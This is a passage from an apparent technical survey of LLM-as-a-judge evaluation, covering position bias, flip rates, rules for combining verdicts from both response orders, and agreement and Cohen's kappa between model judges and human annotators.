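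Average flip rates rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, even though JudgeBench contains many mathematics and coding problems, the categories where Zheng and colleagues found that judges were steadiest. These problems are hard, and a judge that can't tell which solution is correct may find both equally plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the correct response most often, had lower flip rates on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. In the order-effect formula, $g$ is the gap that the judge perceives, so the same pair can be close for one judge and easy for another.

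### Close pairs and newer judges

Many MT-Bench pairs contain answers of unequal quality, so the audit's low flip rates don't show how newer judges would do on Zheng and colleagues' nearly identical answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It uses 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges compared every pair of answers in both orders.

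All the judges did worse on the hard set, with about three times as many inconsistent verdicts as on the easy set. Even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was inconsistent on 35% of pairs of similar answers. The questions and answers differ, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of progress, but they suggest that close pairs were still a problem for the leading judges of 2025.

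Small judges showed much more position bias. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, swapping the two responses changed 76.2% of verdicts from Llama 3 8B, 44.4% from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 25.3% from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Feng and colleagues found that human judges were also inconsistent, at a rate of 33.2% on complex tasks by the same measure. This measure counts every inconsistency, so it doesn't show that people favoured one position. But a judge model that changes a quarter of its verdicts on close pairs may be at least as stable as a person.

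Han and Kim's tie rates give an indirect upper limit on position bias in the judges of late 2026, because the ties include every battle in which swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner. Such reversals occurred in at most 11.6% of battles judged by Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.1% of those judged by GPT-6 Luna, and probably in fewer, since some of the ties were genuine.

### Results by criterion and language

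Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in their PRIMEAPE comparisons. On average across the twelve judges, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same. Judges picked the first position in both orders in 15.0% of cases and the second position in 4.2%. The remaining 16% of verdicts changed between a tie and a winner. Researchers who counted only reversed winners would miss these changes.

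Three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, pull the average down. The other nine judges kept 73% of their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent, at 87.4%.

Mikhailov and colleagues also gave each judge a position score. They counted each verdict for the first position as +1, each verdict for the second as −1 and each tie as 0, then took the average.

| Judge | Position score | First in both orders | Second in both orders | Verdicts kept |
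|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B both had position scores close to zero, but Qwen3-32B changed almost a third of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 only an eighth. GPT-5 slightly favored the second position, yet its individual verdicts were much more stable than Qwen3-32B's.

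The average position score was highest for relevance (+0.20) and lowest for naturalness (+0.06). By language, it was about +0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and between +0.07 and +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language may not be the cause, because the English set included responses from older models and different tasks, and the French and Hindi tests used a different prompt from the others. The Yoruba tests used the same prompt as the English ones, so the prompt can't explain all of the difference.

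### A strong second-position preference on summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. They prompted each judge to reply with only one letter, indicating the first summary, the second or a tie. All three judges favoured the second position. The last column below gives the paper's estimates, converted to the $b$ of the order-effect formula.

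| Judge | Verdicts changed by a swap | First in both orders | Second in both orders | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues analyse 1,000 SummEval comparisons elsewhere in the paper. If these counts come from the same set, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 91% of the pairs. A $b$ of −4.7 means that, excluding ties, the model would pick the first of two equally good summaries less than 1% of the time. At that strength, its verdict reflects the order of the summaries more than their quality.

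In Norman and colleagues' audit, the same judge had a flip rate of only 12.3% on MT-Bench, so a low flip rate on chat questions doesn't show that a judge is safe to use on summaries. The SummEval result is more relevant to Reddit TL;DR comparisons, although TL;DR summaries are much shorter and the judge is usually prompted to write a sentence comparing them before giving its verdict.

### Why the direction changes

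Two of the judges favoured different positions in different studies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position in PRIMEAPE and on 21 of 29 tasks in Yagubyan's study, but on SummEval it favoured the second by ten to one. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) favoured the second position with the Vicuna Team's prompt and the first with Zheng and colleagues' default prompt.

Both the task and the prompt changed in these comparisons, so their effects can't be separated. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the prompt by testing the same judge on the same pairs of answers with and without worked examples. Without examples, GPT-3.5 favoured the first position on 50.0% of pairs and the second on 1.2%. With three examples, it favoured the first on 16.2% and the second on 28.7%. Changing the prompt alone can therefore reverse the direction of the bias. Nobody has yet reported the matching test for Claude Haiku 4.5,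 in which it would judge the same summaries with and without an explanation before the verdict.

The cause of position bias is still uncertain. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the models' left-to-right processing, and left the question for later work. With left-to-right processing, the judge can refer to the first response while processing the second, but not the reverse. This may contribute to the bias, but it can't alone determine the direction, because models that all process text this way favour different positions, and GPT-3.5 favoured a different position when its prompt changed.

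Feng and colleagues suggest that judges make up a new standard for each comparison, even when the question is the same, which they call "situational preference". As evidence, they found that having a judge write its own criteria first reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%.

The GPT-3.5 and Vicuna answers that Zheng and colleagues swapped as an example fit this explanation. The question was about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-4 rated whichever answer came first "more detailed". It cited dress code and language when one answer was first, and titles and eye contact when the other was. Each answer contained the details cited for it, so either set of reasons would look reasonable to someone who saw only one order. But GPT-4 may have chosen by position and then produced reasons to match. A 16.1% reduction also leaves most of the inconsistency unexplained.

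## Ways to correct for position and what they do to the table

Most corrections for position bias vary the order of the responses and combine the results. The rule for combining them changes the win, tie and loss columns. One common rule gives Vicuna an expected win rate of 37.5% against ChatGPT, and another gives it at most 23.8% from the same GPT-4 verdicts.

### Random order

The cheapest correction is to randomise the order of the two responses in each pair. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a short program that does this, calls the judge once and translates the winner back to the right model. The program returns only the verdict, so a researcher who adapts it should also save the order to be able to check later whether the judge favoured one position.

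Randomizing the order of the two answers needs no extra judge calls, and the tie column contains only ties that the judge declared. Each model comes first about half the time, so its expected win rate is the average of its win rates in the two positions. On 80 questions, GPT-4 gave Vicuna 41 wins over ChatGPT when Vicuna came first and 19 when it came second, so Vicuna's expected win rate under random order is 37.5%.

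### A win only when both orders agree

Under the strict rule, the judge reads each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. A model wins only if the judge prefers its response both times, and if the two verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie. Zheng and colleagues used this rule and called it "conservative", and they described random order as more "aggressive". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the strict rule.

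The counts that Wang and colleagues published are enough to work out roughly what the strict rule would do to their results. Let $x$ be the number of questions that Vicuna won in both orders. It can't exceed 19, the number Vicuna won when its answers came second. Vicuna won $41-x$ questions only when first and $19-x$ only when second, and GPT-4's verdict changed on 37 questions in total, so

$$(41-x) + (19-x) \le 37, \qquad x \ge 11.5.$$

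The strict rule therefore gives Vicuna between 12 and 19 wins, and at least 37 ties. The same calculation works for the other three comparisons.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Average win rate over both orders | Strict win rate | Strict tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 37.5% | 15.0–23.8% | at least 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 90.0–92.5% | at least 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 42.5% | 1.3–2.5% | at least 82.5% |
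| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 63.8% | 37.5% | at least 52.5% |

The rule hardly matters when GPT-4 compares Vicuna with Alpaca, because few verdicts changed. When ChatGPT compares Vicuna's answers with its own, the rule leaves Vicuna with one or two wins out of 80 and ChatGPT with at most 13. Both counts are low, which points to an unstable judge rather than weak answers from Vicuna.

These counts also show how much noise random ordering would add. In GPT-4's comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT, Vicuna won in exactly one order on 22 to 36 questions. With a random order, chance would decide whether Vicuna won each of those questions, so its win rate would have a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points before any other source of error.

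### When one of the two verdicts is a tie

A judge may prefer a response in one order and declare a tie in the other. The strict rule counts the pair as a tie, while a looser rule counts it as a win. The table shows a model's half-credit score for each combination of verdicts.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Average of the two | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win and win | 1 | 1 | 1 |
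| Win and tie | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Win and loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie and tie | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tie and loss | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss and loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a response wins in one order and ties in the other, the strict rule ignores this weak sign that it is better, and the looser rule counts it as a full win. Averaging the half-credit scores from the two orders avoids both errors. For Vicuna against ChatGPT, with GPT-4 as the judge, the number of wins under the looser rule could be anywhere from 12 to 48, because the published counts don't show how often a win was paired with a tie.

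Such pairs can be common. On SummEval, Zhang and colleagues found that 36 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 changed verdicts and 113 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 did not favour the same position both times. In most of these cases, one of the two verdicts was presumably a tie.

### The same half-credit score, but a different win rate

If the judge never declares a tie itself, the strict rule and random order give the same half-credit score on average. Let $w$ and $t$ be the shares of wins and ties under the strict rule. Every tie comes from a pair whose winner changed with the order, so $t$ is the flip rate. Under random order, each of those pairs is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the expected win rate is $w + t/2$, which is also the strict rule's half-credit score.

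Suppose a model wins 40% of pairs in both orders, loses 30% in both, and gets a different verdict in each order on the other 30%.

| Procedure | Win | Tie | Loss | Half-credit | Tie-excluded | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 57.1% | +10 |
| Random order (expected) | 55% | 0% | 45% | 55% | 55% | +10 |

A reader who compares a 40% win rate from one paper with a 55% win rate from another could mistake a difference in procedure for a difference between models.

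The two procedures also differ in precision. The standard error formula for wins, ties and losses gives a variance per comparison of $1-(w-l)^2$ under random order and $1-t-(w-l)^2$ under the strict rule. With 100 prompts, the half-credit score in this example has a standard error of 5.0 points under random order and 4.2 under the strict rule.

But the strict rule needs 200 judge calls for those 100 prompts. If a researcher used the same 200 calls to judge 200 prompts once each, with the answers in random order, the standard error would be 3.5 points. For two closely matched models, random order on twice as many prompts is more precise when the flip rate is below about 50%. The strict rule makes more sense when the prompt set is fixed, as with the 80 Vicuna questions, or when the researcher also wants to measure position bias.

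### Why close results move towards even

Random order stops position bias from favouring one model, but the biased verdicts stay in the data as noise. In the order-effect formula, where $g$ is the quality gap and $b$ the advantage of coming first, the expected win rate under random order is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(g+b) + \sigma(g-b)\big].$$

This is always closer to 50% than $\sigma(g)$, the win rate with an unbiased judge. The table uses the biases that Zhang and colleagues estimated on SummEval and assumes a gap of $g = 1$ for every pair.

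| Judge | Estimated $b$ | Win rate with no bias | Win rate under random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.2 | 73.1% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.1 | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.7 | 73.1% | 51.0% |

A moderate position bias has little effect on the results, but one as strong as Claude Haiku 4.5's hides almost the whole difference between the models. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't fix this by itself, because verdicts that change with the order become ties, and a score that counts each tie as half a win still moves towards 50%.

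Dropping those ties has the opposite effect. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent, the log-odds that a model wins in both orders rather than losing in both are

$$(g+b) + (g-b) = 2g.$$

The position bias cancels, but the quality gap counts twice, so all three judges in the table would give a tie-excluded win rate of 88.1%, well above the unbiased 73.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 would also decide only about 3 pairs in 100.

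### Estimating the bias and removing it

A researcher who can estimate $b$ can correct for it directly. For Vicuna against ChatGPT, GPT-4's win rates in the two orders implied a gap of −0.56, so an unbiased judge would give Vicuna a win rate of about 36%. This is close to the 37.5% average of the two orders because GPT-4's bias was moderate.

*DIAL* (2026) estimates the models' scores and the effect of display order together, using several judge models and a limited number of human comparisons. It builds on versions of the Bradley–Terry model with a term for display order, which date to Davidson and Beaver in 1977.

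Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, proposed a correction that works on the judge's probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to the first response, they replace it with

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + 1 - p}.$$

$\alpha$ is set so that each position wins half of a set of comparisons. The first response then wins only if the judge gives it a probability $p$ above $1/(1+\alpha)$, instead of above 50%. In the order-effect formula, the right value is $\alpha = e^{-b}$, so a judge with $b = 0.5$ would need to give the first response a probability above 62%.

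This correction adds no ties. Once a researcher has estimated $\alpha$, each new pair needs only one judge call if the judge's probabilities are available. Otherwise, the researcher must estimate them from many repeated answers. Liusie and colleagues tested small open models on tasks including summaries and dialogue, and found that the correction helped most when the bias was large.

The comparisons used to set $\alpha$ must include both orders. If Vicuna's answers always came first, forcing each position to win half the time would erase any real difference in quality. Using a single $\alpha$ also assumes the same bias on every prompt, although GPT-4's preference for the first position was far stronger on humanities questions than on mathematics.

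### What a tie from a swap means

A pair may become a tie under the strict rule because the responses are almost equally good, the judge is inconsistent, or position bias is strong enough to hide a clear difference. On Shen and colleagues' Reddit summaries, for example, people found a winner in most of the pairs that GPT-4 left tied.

Leaving these ties out can make a biased judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When both the judge and the person chose a winner, Claude-v1 agreed with the person 84% of the time and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. But those cases made up 48% of Claude-v1's comparisons and 63% of GPT-4's. With ties included, agreement was 53% for Claude-v1 and 64% for GPT-4.

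In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the strict rule with five judges on two kinds of data. The figures below show how often each judge matched the correct label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, strict | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
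| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The human labels in MT-Bench include ties, so a tie that results from swapping the responses can be correct. In LLMBar, one response in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, so every tie counts as an error. The gains on MT-Bench were small, and none remained significant after Soumik corrected for the number of tests. Three of the drops on LLMBar remained significant, those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama.

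Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts and advises against it on data like LLMBar. Swapping does discard them, but when the winner changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single call gets about half of these pairs right by luck. The strict rule gives these pairs no credit, so GPT-4o's 11-point fall suggests that its verdict switched between right and wrong on about 22% of pairs. Giving half credit for ties would remove most of the fall.

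Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less for all five judges. The test used pairs of identical responses, which Zheng and colleagues' judges already rated as ties in 2023, so it provides little evidence about position bias when responses differ slightly.

### Averaging before choosing a winner

The strict rule discards how strongly the judge preferred one response over the other. Suppose a judge scores responses A and B 9 and 7 in one order, then 7 and 8 with the order swapped. Under the strict rule, this is a tie. Averaging the scores across both orders gives A 8 and B 7.5, so A wins.

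Wang and colleagues had the judge write an explanation before giving scores, repeated this $k$ times in each order, and averaged all $2k$ scores for each response. Only equal averages give a tie, so the table will usually show far fewer ties than under the strict rule.

Three of the researchers also labelled the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. The table shows how often each method matched their majority label. In the first four rows, the answers were in random order, and each figure is the average of 100 runs.

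| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before the explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| One explanation first | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
| Three explanations | 58.7% | 53.2% | $3.19 |
| Six explanations | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |

GPT-4's accuracy rose by 9.8 points in total, but most of the gain came from writing and repeating the explanations. At the same cost, showing the answers in both orders instead of getting six explanations with the answers in a random order added 1.6 points, or about one question out of 80. The same change added 3.1 points for ChatGPT, which had a much stronger position bias. The individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, although each researcher's own label counted toward that majority.

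In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) averaged the judge's probabilities instead of its scores. If a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other, the two verdicts conflict, but the average of 65% favours A.

The test used pairs with a known preferred response and counted a tie as half a point. When Llama 3.1 8B could declare ties, averaging before choosing a winner raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. So conflicting verdicts still contained a lot of information about which response was better.

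The benefit was much smaller for a stronger judge. When the judges had to pick a winner, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 68.9% to 74.2% for Llama but only from 88.4% to 88.6% for GPT-4o. But averaging first also raised the squared error of Llama's verdicts on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner is a larger error than a tie.

Scoring a pair in both orders can also show how much of a result comes from order. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents on a scale where a positive score means the agent shown second did better. The average score for the end result was −0.39 with Claude Opus 4.7 first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second, and 0.35 with the order swapped. Half the difference between these scores is Opus's lead, 0.37, and half their sum is the effect of order, −0.02.

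The order effects were similarly small on the other four measures and when two runs of the same model competed. But these are averages over many tasks, so changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

### Making the judge more consistent

Some researchers try to change the judge's behaviour instead of correcting its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, showing a win for A, a win for B and a tie. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, so the strict rule would turn fewer verdicts into ties, but the longer prompt cost four times as much.

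Adding examples to the prompt made GPT-4's verdicts more stable but not noticeably more accurate, since its agreement with people on MT-Bench stayed about the same. Zheng and colleagues kept the prompt without examples for their main experiments.

Better instructions sometimes reduce ties and improve agreement with people. Soumik combined the strict rule with a prompt that made the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. Compared with the strict rule and a plain prompt, this cut Claude Sonnet 4's tie rate on MT-Bench from 32.8% to 12.5% and raised its agreement with people from 58.8% to 69.5%. Soumik attributes the fall in ties to more consistent verdicts, although the totals also include ties that the judge itself declared. On LLMBar, however, Llama's accuracy was lower with the combined method (53.5%) than with a single plain call (66.5%).

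Developers can also train a judge to ignore order. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow explicit criteria. They then used DPO on pairs of judgments in which the preferred judgment stayed the same when features such as order, length or formatting changed. Finally, they rewarded the model when the scores it gave responses separately were consistent with its comparisons of them.

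Agreement with human labels on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. A version without the DPO stage reached 75.7%, so training against these biases added only about one point. Yang and colleagues' consistency score also rose, from 60.6% to 65.5%, but it compares scores given to each answer separately with pairwise verdicts and doesn't measure whether verdicts change when the answers are swapped. A trained judge could remove the need for a second call for each pair, but researchers would first need to swap the answers in a sample of their own pairs to check that its verdicts stay the same.

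### What a methods section should disclose

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which compares ways of building systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives most of the details of its judging. The judge was GPT-5.1, run at temperature zero with a fixed seed. It read every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 queries with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

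For a reader to interpret a win, tie and loss table, the methods section should give:

- the exact version of the judge, its full prompt and its settings, including temperature and any built-in reasoning;
- whether the judge read each pair once in random order or twice, and how many calls it made in total;
- the rule for a win paired with a loss, a win paired with a tie, and an answer that the script couldn't read;
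- the number of ties that the judge declared and, separately, the number that came from conflicting verdicts;
- the data used to estimate any correction for position, and whether the same data appear in the table.

When the judge reads both orders, the most useful addition is a three-by-three table of counts. Its rows show the verdict when a model comes first, and its columns show the verdict when that model comes second. From those nine numbers, a reader can calculate the flip rate, the first-position preference and the result under any of the rules for combining verdicts. The counts would also give a single figure for Vicuna's strict win rate against ChatGPT, instead of a range from 15.0% to 23.8%.

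## How far model judges agree with people

A judge model can give the same verdict in both response orders and still pick a different response from the one people would choose, so researchers need human labels to check it.

Human labels take time and money. Zheng and colleagues paid labellers $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took an average of 12 minutes per pair to judge five criteria and explain each choice. At their average pay of $25 an hour, one set of labels for all 2,205 pairs comes to about $11,000. Wang and colleagues put the cost of labelling 80 pairs at $30 per person, compared with $2 for the simplest GPT-4 method.

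People also disagree with one another. In Stiennon and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A judge can't agree with both of two people who chose different responses, so its agreement rate with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree among themselves.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose a person and a judge model each compare 100 pairs of responses, with these invented results:

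| Person's verdict | Judge: win | Judge: tie | Judge: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 34 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Tie | 11 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| Loss | 4 | 1 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 49 | 5 | 46 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 34 + 3 + 30 = 67 pairs, so agreement is 67%. Some of that would happen even if the judge ignored the responses and handed out its 49 wins, 5 ties and 46 losses at random. The agreement expected by chance is

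$$p_e = 0.40 \times 0.49 + 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.46 \approx 0.37.$$

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two judges cover. With observed agreement $p_o$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.67 - 0.37}{1 - 0.37} \approx 0.48.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The same judge agrees with the person much more often when ties are left out. The person chose a winner in 75 pairs, and the judge chose the same one in 64 of them, or 85%. Dropping the two pairs that the judge called a tie raises the figure to 88%.

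### The MT-Bench study

The best-known comparison of GPT-4 with people comes from Zheng and colleagues. Six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and a follow-up to each. The researchers recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, and counted them as experts. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers gave them instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt, but also asked them to use the tie button "sparsely". GPT-4's verdicts follow the strict rule, which counts a comparison as a tie if the two verdicts conflict when the answers swap order.

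The table shows agreement, with the number of votes in brackets.

| Votes compared | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, winners only | 85% (859) | 81% (479) | 50% |
| First answers, ties included | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | 33% |
| Follow-ups, winners only | 85% (864) | 82% (474) | 50% |
| Follow-ups, ties included | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) | 33% |

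The figure of more than 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people counts only votes in which both chose a winner. For the first answers, this excludes 484 of the 1,343 votes, or 36%. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on only about a third of the excluded votes, the rate expected from random verdicts. People had similar trouble agreeing with each other on ties, and the same rule excludes 34% of the comparisons between two people.

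On the first answers, GPT-4's agreement with people was four points higher than people's agreement with each other, but this lead is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 2 points if every vote is independent, and larger in practice because each labeller voted many times. On the follow-ups, people agreed with each other slightly more than with GPT-4 when ties were counted. The study supports the claim that GPT-4 agreed with these labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, but not that it agreed more often.

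The 85% agreement rate is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with the most unequal ones. For an SFT model and a DPO model trained from it, agreement is probably closer to 70%.

Labellers who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its explanation. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out something they had missed. But labellers who agreed with GPT-4 didn't see a counterargument, so the study couldn't measure how many people would change their minds after reading any fluent explanation.

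### Agreement and kappa in the 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with the MT-Bench human votes. The judges matched people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. A judge with about 85% agreement had a kappa near 0.48. The researchers call the gap between agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement of about one third.

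Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. Correcting 85% for one-third chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. The invented table of 100 pairs also has 85% agreement without the person's ties and a kappa of 0.48 with them. Kappa would be 0.71 if it were calculated only on the 75 pairs that the person didn't call ties.

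The 2023 results show the same pattern. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.49 and 0.45. So a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is low in absolute terms but roughly what another person would achieve. A paper that reports both agreement and kappa should calculate them on the same votes.

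The audit also used two benchmarks with clearer answers, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table gives some of the judges' kappas, with their ranks among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
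| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Part of this change is noise, since Llama's twelve-place lead over MiniMax on MT-Bench is a difference of only 0.035 in kappa, and each kappa has a standard error of about 0.015 even if the 2,391 comparisons are independent.

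The benchmarks also test different abilities. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa almost doubled on JudgeBench but barely changed on MT-Bench. A better judge can find more of the correct answers on JudgeBench, but it can't predict every vote on MT-Bench, because two people agree only about two thirds of the time. A researcher choosing a judge for Reddit summaries or dialogue therefore can't rely on its rank on a test of mathematics and coding, and small differences on MT-Bench don't help much either.

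### What the human baseline measures

Matching the rate at which two people agree is a weaker result for a model judge than it may seem. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B on a question. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore exceed the human agreement rate, so a judge that only equals it is missing some of the preferences people share.

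On the first answers, individual labellers agreed with the majority vote 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them, compared with 85% and 66% for GPT-4. But this comparison favours people unfairly, because each labeller's own vote counts towards the majority.

The same problem affects the human baseline in Wang and colleagues' study. The three annotators had an average match of 71.7% and a kappa of 0.54, which looks clearly better than the 62.5% and 0.37 for GPT-4's best automatic method.

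Suppose instead that three people chose win, tie or loss at random. All three would agree on one ninth of the pairs, and exactly two would agree on two thirds. On average, each person would match the majority

$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

of the time, even counting three-way splits as misses. An outside judge choosing at random would match a given label only 33% of the time. So part of the humans' nine-point lead over GPT-4 comes from voting on the answer key.

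We can also use the published percentages to estimate how often two of these annotators agreed. If at least two of them chose the same verdict on every question, all three agreed on 12 of the 80 questions, and any two agreed 43% of the time on average. Any three-way splits would make that average somewhat higher. A fairer baseline would compare each annotator with the other two, and GPT-4 with the same two people.

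*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for judges of software engineering tasks, such as summarising code. It groups items by how much people agreed on them, then compares the judge with a person held out of each group. In three benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person overall. GPT-4 Turbo had appeared to do better than people on code summaries that raters disagreed on. A control using only human ratings produced the same apparent advantage, so it came from how the original comparison combined ratings and selected items.

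### Equal agreement, different win rates

Researchers usually accept a label from any competent annotator. If a judge model agrees with annotators as often as they agree with each other, replacing an annotator with the model should therefore do little harm, and it costs much less. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument when they call GPT-4 a scalable way to approximate human preferences.

But the agreement rate doesn't show which model benefits when the judge and people disagree. Suppose people as a group prefer model A's response on 50 of 100 pairs and model B's on the other 50. Each person disagrees with the group on 20% of pairs, at random and in both directions. The judge also disagrees with the group on 20% of pairs, but always in favour of A.

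Suppose two people choose between two responses, and each independently matches the group's choice on 80% of pairs. They agree when both match the group or both differ from it, which happens on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. A judge that also independently matches the group on 80% of pairs agrees with an individual equally often, by the same calculation.

| Who gives the verdicts | Agreement with another person | Kappa | Expected win rate for A |
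|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 68% | 0.36 | 50% |
| The judge model | 68% | 0.36 | 70% |

Agreement and kappa are identical, but the judge's labels give A a clear win when people see no difference. With more prompts, the individuals' random disagreements would average out, but the judge's win rate for A would stay at 70%.

Model judges have consistent biases. In the MT-Bench study that found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people, GPT-4 gave its own responses a higher win rate than people did.

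Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with the human labels. When one judge disagreed with the human label, another also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human label was different. Most often, the judges all preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

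One annotator assigned each of those human labels and a second person reviewed it, so most people may have sided with the judges in some of the cases counted as unanimous errors. Even so, agreement among several judge models is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Averaging repeated trials of the same judge doesn't remove its consistent preferences. In Yagubyan's study, different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time, less often than a judge agreed with itself across trials.

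### Tests for replacing annotators

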